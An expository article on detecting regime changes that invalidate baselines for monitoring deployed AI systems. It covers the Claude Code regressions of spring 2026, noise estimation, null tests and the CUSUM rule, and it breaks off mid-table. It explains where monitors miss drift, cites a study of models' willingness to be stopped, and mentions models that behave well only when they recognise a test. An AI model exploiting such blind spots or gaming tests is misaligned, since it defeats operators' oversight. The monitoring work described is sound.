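# Detecting regime changes that invalidate baselines used for monitoring deployed AI systems

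## What a monitoring baseline is and how it stops being valid

A company that offers an AI system to the public usually keeps monitoring it after release. It counts how often the system refuses a request, how many replies a safety filter flags, how many tasks succeed and how many users complain. Whether a flag rate of 2.6% on a Tuesday is worrying depends on what is normal for Tuesdays. The baseline is the record of what is normal. It consists of the earlier data and the average, spread and recurring patterns estimated from it.

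Suppose a chat assistant answers many thousands of people a day. Each day a scorer (the person, classifier or AI judge that turns a reply into a number or a label) checks a random 2,000 replies and flags the ones that break the rules. Over eight weeks the scorer flags an average of 2.0% of replies, with 2.2% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, when people ask for different things. After adjusting for that weekly pattern, the daily figure has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, roughly what chance alone produces in a sample of 2,000. A Tuesday reading of 2.6% is therefore a little over one standard deviation above the weekday average and needs no action.

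*MOSS* (2026) describes a working monitor for search and recommendation systems that uses an AI judge for scoring. After every run, the monitor saves the mean and median score, the share of scored pairs at or below an alert threshold, and the judge's identity to a history file. It then computes baselines over two windows of that history and compares the current run with them.

Judging today's reading this way assumes that the process behind the old readings hasn't changed, with the same system, similar users and the same scoring. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this assumption in the notation of change-point detection, the branch of statistics concerned with finding when a series starts to behave differently. The reading at time $t$, written $Z_t$, follows a distribution $F_0$ before some unknown time $\kappa$ and a distribution $F_1$ after it.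 The baseline is an estimate of $F_0$, so after $\kappa$ it describes a process that no longer exists. A lasting change of this kind is a regime change, and $\kappa$ is its change point. The paper classes changes in refusal behaviour, unsafe replies and retrieval reliability as regime changes rather than isolated errors. That seems right, since a new habit of refusing also affects later readings, unlike a single bad answer.

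### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, went through several regime changes within seven weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The tool seemed less intelligent |
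| A bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned so long that the interface appeared frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default. Users could raise it again, but most kept the lower default.

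The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can use its reasons for earlier edits at each turn. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the code cleared it at every turn from then on. Those requests also missed the cache, a stored copy that reduces the cost of repeated requests. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

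The April 16 change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. It capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic shipped it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing that week with the week before had to separate the effects of two changes.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The bug didn't affect people who never left a session idle, and the new default didn't affect people who had set the effort level by hand. The complaint figures span six change points in 47 days, counting the repairs. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three faults affected anyone on the current version, yet Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that many developers found Claude increasingly bad at following instructions.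 Complaints lag the behaviour that causes them, so they are a poor guide to when that behaviour changed.

In early March, Anthropic began looking into reports that Claude Code had gotten worse, and at first found them hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes users who felt the company had spent weeks implying nothing was wrong. Some of that anger looks fair, but a product with this many users draws complaints every day, and a modest rise stands out only against a good baseline.

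Anthropic's internal tests did register a small loss of intelligence from the change in effort setting, which the company accepted in exchange for much shorter waits. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the failure when it reports that internal testing caught none of the three problems. Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and daily use by staff all failed to reveal the caching bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to how the tool displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week.

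Anthropic initially missed the effect of the length limits because of its choice of tests. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression on the evaluations it ran. During the later investigation, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has not named that evaluation or reported how much its results vary between identical runs, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable the 3% figure is. Drops of this size are easy to miss. If two versions each attempt a separate set of 500 tasks and pass about 70% of them, the difference between their pass rates has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points from chance alone.

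Outside estimates were much higher. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security issues and task completion. The figures are compatible because the 3% comes from one prompt change on one test, while Kennedy's covers whatever mix of faults his team encountered.

The API, which other software uses to call the model directly, was unaffected. An operator who monitored Claude by sending it test questions through the API would have seen steady results for the whole seven weeks.

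### Outliers, shifts, drifts and changed patterns

An outlier is a reading far from the baseline that leaves later readings unaffected. Suppose the assistant with the 2.0% flag rate has a rate of 4.5% one Tuesday because somebody pasted the same forbidden request thousands of times, and the rate is back at 2.2% on Wednesday. The baseline remains valid if the operator excludes that Tuesday from it. Including that day in an eight-week record would raise the estimated standard deviation from 0.3 to about 0.43 percentage points and make every later alarm less sensitive.

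In a level shift, the rate moves suddenly to a new average and stays there. For example, every reading from one Monday on might be 0.6 points higher than before. The old average is then wrong, though the old spread may still be valid. On that first Monday, nobody can tell a level shift from an outlier, because the two differ only in the readings that follow. A shift that is large for a small group of users may barely change the overall rate. If the flag rate doubles from 2% to 4% in 5% of conversations, the overall rate rises by 0.1 points, a third of one standard deviation.

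Drift is a gradual change with no single date. If the rate rises by 0.02 points a day, no day looks different from the one before, but after a month the assistant is 0.6 points worse. Drift is especially hard to detect for operators who update their baseline by averaging the last four weeks, because that average rises too. It stays about 0.3 points, or one standard deviation, below the current rate however long the drift continues. A sudden change can also look like drift in the total figure when users install the new version over several weeks.

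The average can hold still while the baseline fails in other ways. If a budget cut shrinks the daily sample from 2,000 replies to 200, the rate still averages 2.0%, but its standard deviation goes from 0.3 to 1.0 points, and limits drawn for the old spread will set off alarms every few days. A narrowing of the spread does the opposite damage, because the old limits are then too loose and real changes pass inside them. Or the seasonal pattern changes: families take up the assistant, the weekend rate climbs from 1.5% to 2.2%, and the weekday rate slips to 1.9%. The weekly average has hardly moved, yet every Saturday now looks alarming against the old baseline. (Statistical agencies feared a distortion of this kind in 2020, when the pandemic threatened the seasonal factors in their economic series.)

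All of the five except the outlier invalidate the baseline. A level shift or a drift makes its average wrong, and the other two make its spread or its calendar pattern wrong.

### The system, its users and the scoring

The shape of a change is weak evidence of its cause. A lasting rise in flagged replies can come from a change in the AI system, in the people using it, or in the scoring.

The system includes the model's weights, which are the learned numbers inside it, and the product around the model. All three Claude Code faults were in that product. Providers also replace models, sometimes without changing the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed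 by the second test.

Changes in how people use a system can alter its flag rate even when the system itself stays the same. For example, the rate can rise because new customers ask riskier questions or because a trick for getting round the rules spreads on a forum. *MOSS* lists changes in user behaviour and in upstream data as causes of a slow decay in its scores.

When a baseline stops being valid, operators probably suspect the scoring last. An AI judge is also a deployed model, and its provider may swap it without notice. The *MOSS* tests give some idea of how much a judge's performance can shift. With OpenAI's o3 as judge, changes in the prompt or response format moved AUC by roughly 0.04. AUC measures how well scores separate good cases from bad ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The same prompt guidance made GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse judges.

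A change in how data is recorded can also invalidate a baseline. In April 2026 Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, responded to an outside analysis of stored session logs that had found a steep fall in the depth of Claude's reasoning. Cherny said that a recent setting hid the reasoning from the interface and so kept it out of locally stored transcripts, which he thought had probably skewed the analysis. But he also described two real changes that would have affected reasoning depth. On February 9 Anthropic began letting the model decide how long to think, and on March 3 (March 4 in the company's later account) it lowered the default effort. The logs therefore mixed a change in recording with changes in the system. Anyone who used all of February as a baseline for March would also have unknowingly averaged the periods before and after the February 9 change.

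### Two errors, and two times to look

A monitor can raise false alarms or miss real changes, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the operator of the assistant sets an alarm for any day when the rate is more than 0.6 points above normal. An unchanged system will cross that threshold by chance about eight times a year, and someone has to investigate each time. Raising the threshold to 0.9 points cuts false alarms to roughly one every two years. But a lasting rise of 0.6 points would cross the lower threshold on about half of all days and the higher one on only about one day in six, so the operator would usually take longer to detect it. Alarm rules more sophisticated than a single threshold can reduce this trade-off, but they don't eliminate it.

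How hard the decision is also depends on when someone makes it. An operator watching live data has only the readings up to today and must choose between acting now and waiting for more. Someone examining a finished record has readings from both sides of the suspected date and can usually place the change more accurately and estimate its size, but by then users have already experienced it. Anthropic's account of April 23 is retrospective in this way, and the company could also consult its release history, which outsiders mostly could not.

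### What practitioners reported to NIST

There is little settled practice to draw on. Rao, Keller and colleagues surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for federal staff, invited outside experts and a large consortium respectively. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its counts for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) total 216.

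Overall, they find that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Under functionality, the category that asks whether a system continues to work as intended, they list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap, an area that has had too little attention. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed deviation thresholds that would trigger a review. They list detecting degradation and drift as a barrier, a known obstacle to good monitoring. One participant asked how to tell when a model becomes stale. Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators intervene quickly on what they see, which is a fair concern because any intervention may itself be a change point. Correct answers to check a live system against are often late, costly or missing, and how often to monitor remained an open question. User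 feedback offers limited help, and one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

This evidence concerns what practitioners find difficult. It does not include how many operators keep a baseline or how often those baselines fail. The quotations come from notes rather than recordings, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. Still, the complaints are specific. One participant looked beyond detection, saying it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

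## Measuring how much an unchanged system varies

The assistant's daily flag rate varied unusually little in the first eight weeks, only about as much as random sampling would produce. Suppose the operator now has six months of data from a period when nobody changed the model, its instructions or the scorer. The average is still 2.0% and the scorer still checks 2,000 replies a day, but the standard deviation is 0.40 percentage points after the operator removes the weekly pattern.

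Sampling explains only part of that. If the scorer flags each of $n$ independently chosen replies with probability $p$, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2000}} \approx 0.31 \text{ points}.$$

Variances of independent sources add, so the remaining variation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.40^2 - 0.31^2}$, or about 0.25 points. The assistant's underlying flag rate moves by roughly that much from day to day, even though nothing lasting has changed.

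This excess must come from something that affects many replies in the same way on the same day, such as a news story that prompts risky questions, or a server fault. Randomness in the model or an inconsistent scorer can't explain it if they act on each reply separately, because the 0.31 already includes them. The formula depends only on the overall chance of a flag, whether the randomness comes from the question, the answer or the label.

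A larger sample doesn't remove these shared influences. With 20,000 replies a day, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the real one would still be about 0.27. If an operator set limits at three times 0.10, an unchanged system would cross them on more than a quarter of days. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a standard correction. It divides each reading's distance from the average by the standard deviation that sampling predicts, measures how much the results vary from one reading to the next, and widens the limits by that factor. For the assistant's actual, smaller sample, the factor should be about 1.3.

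Changes in the size of the daily sample also matter. In *The I′-chart*, Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) plot monthly blood-sugar averages from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes. Few children came in April 2020 because of the lockdown. That month's average falls outside fixed limits but inside limits that widen to allow for the smaller sample.

### Where the variation comes from

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures the effect on programming agents by running six configurations ten times each on the same tasks. The success rate varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points.

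Hardware is one reason an unchanged system's outputs vary. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran one model at temperature 0 on two machines. The outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added the same numbers in different orders, which changed the rounding. Kaplan's later study of behavioural drift, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. One such gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, often because the model had misread the question. Some of the apparent server effect may therefore come from how a classifier labels confused replies.

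Performance may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly rhythms. They suspect that providers economise when their servers are busy, though they did not test this. The evidence for the rhythms is weaker than the 20% figure suggests, because they tested each of roughly 88 frequencies separately at the 5% level. About four would pass by chance, and they report six peaks. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a smaller check, in which GPT-4.1 ran the same task over five days, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average performance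 stayed fairly stable.

Tschisgale and Wulff's advice to collect data over whole weeks is sound anyway, because users' behavior certainly varies with the day of the week. If the operator left the assistant's weekday pattern in the record, the standard deviation would be 0.51 points instead of 0.40.

When a monitor uses test questions instead of live traffic, the choice of questions adds noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this noise from the variation in a model's answers to a given question. Asking both versions of a model the same questions removes much of the question noise, since a hard question is hard for both. Most of the remaining noise comes from the answers, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. On a 164-question programming test, two models that each pass about half the questions must differ by 11 percentage points for a significant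 result if the comparison ignores the pairing, but only by 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

How much of the variation in scores comes from the judge depends on whether a study measures how consistently judges repeat themselves or compares different judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measures consistency and reports that a model's variation between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the judge's variation in scoring the same answer, measured as variance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also measures consistency, and finds that even a perfectly consistent judge would leave most neighbouring models on one leaderboard statistically indistinguishable. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compares several judges, some more generous than others, and attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark's scores to the judge. An operator who keeps one judge mostly avoids the differences between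 judges until that judge is replaced.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that error bars which ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt become less trustworthy as the sample grows, because more data shrinks the bars without reducing the error from those choices.

### Why thirty days can be worth ten

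Shared influences often last longer than a day. If a news story raises the flag rate on Monday, Tuesday's rate is probably high as well, so Tuesday's reading adds less information than an independent one would. This is autocorrelation. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, gives the number of independent readings that would be equally informative about the average:

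$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between readings $k$ days apart. If the correlation is $a$ after one day, $a^2$ after two and so on, this is approximately $n(1-a)/(1+a)$. With $a = 0.5$, thirty days are worth about ten. The average of thirty readings with a standard deviation of 0.40 is then uncertain by $0.40/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.13 points, and not by $0.40/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.07.

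About 60% of the variance in the assistant's readings is sampling noise that is independent from day to day, so the correlation between readings can't quite reach 0.5. The readings can still be as uninformative as ones with that correlation. Suppose the underlying rate varies slowly, with a correlation of 0.75 from one day to the next. Sampling noise hides most of this, so neighbouring readings correlate at only about 0.3, but the thirty-day average is still uncertain by 0.13 points. An operator who put 0.3 into the short formula would get 0.10. It is safer to check correlations at lags of up to a week or two.

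Autocorrelation also makes the Laney correction too small. The correction is calculated from the differences between neighbouring readings, which are small when the readings wander slowly. In this case the correction factor would be about 1.1 instead of 1.3, and the limits would be too narrow.

### Null tests

A null test compares two samples from a system known to be unchanged, so any difference between them is noise. Kaplan included one in every experiment on output quality by having the unmodified model answer each of 220 prompts twice. An AI judge rated all the answers from 1 to 7. The expected difference between the two sets is zero no matter how biased the judge is, and the measured difference was −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

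Kaplan added a second null test using speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model proposes words and the full model accepts or rejects them. With the strict acceptance rule, the output provably has the same distribution as the full model's own output, apart from rounding, so a difference points to a fault in the software. During development, this test exposed two defects that would otherwise have been mistaken for changes in quality.

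A null test only detects variation that its two samples don't share. If the assistant's operator randomly splits one day's 2,000 replies into two halves, the difference between their flag rates has a standard deviation of 0.63 points, exactly the amount expected from random sampling. The operator needs several comparisons because a bad day affects both halves equally, so this test would never reveal the excess variation.

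| What the operator compares | Variation it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The same replies, scored twice | The scorer's inconsistency |
| The same questions, answered twice on one server | The model's randomness as well |
| The same questions on different servers and days | Effects of hardware and load as well |
| Live replies from different ordinary weeks | Changes in what users ask as well |

The last comparison is the closest to what a live monitor does, but it is also the hardest to interpret because nobody can be sure that two weeks of real traffic are equivalent. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models that divide the variance among its sources.

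### Kaplan's test of behavioural drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies the null test to safety-related behaviour. Kaplan tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not. Kaplan asked 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, with six paraphrases of each question. Another 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests. A third model classified the replies.

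Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Extra training alone can weaken refusals, so the main comparisons were with a version trained only on correct answers, which isolates the effect of the harmful content.

Every comparison paired replies to the same prompt. Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan calculated the error bars by resampling whole questions. This correlation multiplied the variance of some comparisons by as much as three, so treating each reply as independent would have made their error bars much too narrow.

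In the null test, each of the 40 configurations answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but in both directions, so the average difference was only 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. When the classifier scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness, so adding questions would improve precision much more than improving the classifier would.

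Kaplan then calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that the test would catch 80% of the time:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE.$$

$SE$ is the standard error, the uncertainty of the measured difference. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were that large, half of all measurements would fall short of the threshold. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of detecting the change, called power, from 50% to 80%. Raising power to 90% makes the smallest detectable change 16% larger. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

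On the self-interest questions, the minimum detectable change ranged from about 3 to 11 points. It was smallest for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so had little room to vary. On the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so they could reveal only a large failure.

### A change that depended on one setting

With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful answers gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions at a rate 1.2 points below the version trained on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points below that version. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning reduced a gap of 21 points to 5.

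So a baseline has to record the settings under which the operator collected it, including reasoning mode, reasoning length, temperature, system prompt, server type and the exact scorer. Anthropic changed a setting of this kind in March 2026, when it lowered Claude Code's default effort. A baseline collected with reasoning on doesn't show how the system performs for customers who switch reasoning off to save money.

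A combined score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of the fully harmful version stayed within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. A separate baseline for each behaviour is noisier, but it would have shown this drop.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to commercial systems. Both models are small, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, by fine-tuning on two topics. Most training mixtures had only one training run. The null test compared samples from the same server, so it did not cover differences between servers, which were as large as 3 points. Some of the reasoning-on comparisons spanned servers. This matters for small effects, but not for the 30-point result, which came from a single server. The questions also looked like tests, and Kaplan did not study models that deliberately behave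 well when they recognise a test.

### What "no change found" leaves open

A test that finds no significant change may have been too weak to detect one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of memory in language models, reports that its sample of 172 could reliably detect an effect of about 0.033 on its scale, but the observed effect was 0.009. Detecting an effect that small would take 10 to 15 times as much data, so the pilot could not distinguish a small effect from none.

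The remedy is to report the largest change consistent with the data. Kaplan chose a tolerance of 0.3 rating points in advance and called two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay within it. In the drift study, the 75% harmful version with reasoning on was within 2.9 points of its reference. The measured change for Llama after training on correct medical advice was also small, a fall of 2.2 points, but the interval ran from −8.6 to +4.2, which is compatible with a sizeable loss of alignment.

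Suppose the assistant's operator compares the average flag rate in the thirty days before a software update with the average in the thirty days after. If each average is uncertain by 0.13 percentage points, their difference is uncertain by 0.18, and the minimum detectable change is 0.5 points. An operator who ignored autocorrelation would put it at 0.3. If the flag rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1%, the result is not significant, but the 90% interval extends to a rise of about 0.4 points, so the update may have increased flagged replies by a fifth.

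### Rare behaviours

Some of the behaviours that matter most are much rarer than 2%. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous instructions in 0.1% of replies and an update doubles this to 0.2%. For 80% power with equal samples before and after, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 23{,}500 \text{ replies}.$$

At 2,000 replies a day, that is twelve days on each side of the update. So many replies are needed because the operator would expect only about 23 bad ones before the update and 47 after. The standard error of the difference is about 8, so the expected rise is only just 2.8 standard errors. By the same formula, detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 replies, or a little more than half a day's sample.

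If years of baseline data had established the old rate almost exactly, about 10,000 new replies would be enough. Correlated replies raise the requirement, which could easily double or triple if many come from the same few users.

Scoring errors are probably the bigger obstacle. If the scorer wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies, a doubling of the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2% appears as a rise from 0.6% to 0.7%, and the operator needs about 100,000 replies on each side of the comparison to detect it. For behaviour this rare, it is usually better to have people check every flagged reply, or to use prompts that provoke the behaviour more often.

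### How long to collect, and what to leave out

Anhøj and colleagues warn that control limits become less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 readings. That is a bare minimum for daily AI data, because autocorrelation reduces the information in each reading and each day of the week needs its own estimate. Six weeks of data include only six Mondays, so the Monday average is uncertain by about 0.16 points even if those Mondays are independent. Errors of this size affect the false alarm rate.

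But a longer record is more likely to contain a regime change, as any record of Claude Code from the spring of 2026 would. For the assistant, eight to twelve weeks seems a reasonable compromise for estimating the average. If the weekday pattern and the spread look stable, the operator can estimate them from a longer record.

*Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK Health Security Agency changed its outbreak monitor during the pandemic. The older weekly version learned from five years of data. The daily version used 42 days and included an effect for each day of the week. Those 42 days ran from 56 days ago to 15 days ago, so an outbreak that began last week could not raise the baseline it was compared with.

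An unnoticed incident lasting several days distorts a baseline far more than a single outlier does. If the assistant's flag rate had been 4% for five days of an eight-week record, the average would be only 0.18 points too high, but the standard deviation would rise from 0.40 to about 0.70. If the same incident happened again, limits based on that standard deviation would miss it on many days.

Dórea, McEwen and colleagues (2013), in *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data*, simulated pairs of animal disease outbreaks ten days apart to measure how much detection suffers when the first outbreak stays in the baseline. Three alarm rules caught 9 to 24% fewer days of the second outbreak than of the first. The researchers then replaced each reading above the alarm threshold with the threshold itself before adding it to the baseline. This cut the loss to between 3 and 13%, even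 though their baseline already excluded the latest ten days.

An unchanged system also produces extreme days, so an operator who deletes all of them when cleaning the baseline will underestimate the normal spread and get too many alarms later. The British monitor gives extreme readings less weight instead of discarding them. For an AI system, the operator can often do better by looking for a cause. The operator can delete a day with a logged outage or a flood of identical requests, but should normally keep a high day that has no explanation. Keeping the replies themselves, as the drift study recommends, lets the operator rescore them if doubts arise later.

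## Setting an alarm on live data

The assistant's operator now has a clean baseline averaging 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points after removing the weekly pattern. A new reading arrives every morning, and the operator needs a rule for when to investigate. An obvious choice is an ordinary significance test that raises an alarm whenever the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large in an unchanged system) is below 5%. If the operator tests each day's reading on its own, an unchanged system causes a false alarm every 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one in a month is nearly 80%.

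Pooling the data across days doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating. Suppose the operator ships a software update and every morning compares the average of all days since then with the baseline. Each comparison alone has a 5% risk of a false alarm, but the operator reacts to the first significant result. If the update changed nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten mornings and 37% after a hundred. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, points out that in theory this chance reaches 100% if the testing never stops.

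*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls repeatedly checking results as data arrive "peeking" and says it looks entirely reasonable to the person doing it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. Computing an ordinary p-value after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, severely inflated the false positive rate. A test designed for repeated looks kept the rate below 5%.

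An operator has to check a monitor every day, so they can't avoid peeking by waiting for a planned sample, as a scientist can. Limiting the lifetime risk of a false alarm to 5% isn't sensible either for a monitor that runs for years, because a rule that strict becomes slow to react. Designers therefore accept some false alarms and control how often they happen. They measure this by the average run length, which is the mean number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed. They weigh it against the detection delay, which is the time between a change point and the alarm it causes.

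*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, illustrates the conflict with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see by eye. With an alarm threshold of 2, the detector caught the change 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

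### The cumulative sum rule

That detector was CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up evidence over many days, so a run of slightly high readings can cause an alarm even if no single one looks unusual.

To derive it, first express each reading as a number of standard deviations above the baseline: $z_t = (x_t - 2.0)/0.40$. In an unchanged system $z_t$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the smallest rise worth catching would move the mean to $\delta$. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a reading is after the change, under density $f_1$, with how probable it is before, under $f_0$. For normally distributed readings its logarithm is

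$$\log\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)} = -\frac{(z_t-\delta)^2}{2} + \frac{z_t^2}{2} = \delta\left(z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

This is positive when the reading is closer to the new mean than to the old one. If the days are independent, their logarithms add, so the evidence for a change that began on day $j$ is the sum from $j$ to today. Nobody knows $j$, so Page's rule uses whichever start date gives the largest sum. Dividing by the constant $\delta$ and writing $k$ for $\delta/2$ gives

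$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ \max_{j \le t}\ \sum_{i=j}^{t}(z_i - k)\right).$$

There is no need to search all the dates again each morning. If yesterday's sum was positive, its start date is still the best one. If it was zero, the only candidate is today. The whole calculation therefore reduces to one line:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

While nothing has changed, subtracting $k$ pulls the sum down towards zero. After a rise of $\delta$, the sum climbs by $\delta/2$ a day on average until it crosses a threshold $h$.

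For the assistant, a lasting rise from 2.0% to 2.4% is one standard deviation, so $\delta = 1$ and $k = 0.5$. The example below uses a threshold of 5 and covers two weeks, with the true rate rising to 2.4% on day 5.

| Day | Flag rate (%) | $z$ | $z - 0.5$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | −0.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
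| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 11 | 2.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 3.50 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| 14 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes on day 14, the tenth day at the new rate. No reading was more than two standard deviations above the baseline. The sum was last zero on day 4, which suggests that the change began on day 5, though there are better ways to date a change after the alarm.

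With $\delta = 1$, the sum is exactly the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a sum of 5 means the readings are about 150 times as probable with a change on the best-fitting date as with no change. These are not odds of 150 to 1, because the rule selects the date after the data are seen and is applied again every day.

The derivation also works for counts, and a count model suits rare behaviours better than a normal approximation does. Suppose the operator expects two dangerous replies among each day's 2,000 and wants to catch a doubling to four. *Statistical Process Control*, a lecture course (Bourazas, 2026), gives the amount to subtract from each day's count as $(4-2)/(\ln 4 - \ln 2)$, or about 2.9. If the scorer makes no mistakes, a threshold that allows one false alarm in roughly a thousand days should catch the doubling in about seven days.

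### Comparison with a three-standard-deviation limit

The Shewhart chart is an older and simpler alternative to CUSUM. It raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from the average. The software company SAS publishes run lengths (the number of readings before an alarm) for CUSUM charts. For the Shewhart chart, the mean time to an alarm is one divided by the daily chance of crossing the limit. The table compares the two charts when both look only for rises, the readings are independent and normally distributed, and the baseline is known exactly.

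| Lasting rise in the flag rate | CUSUM ($k=0.5$, $h=5$): mean days to alarm | Upper limit at three standard deviations: mean days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 931 | 741 |
| 0.2 points | 38 | 161 |
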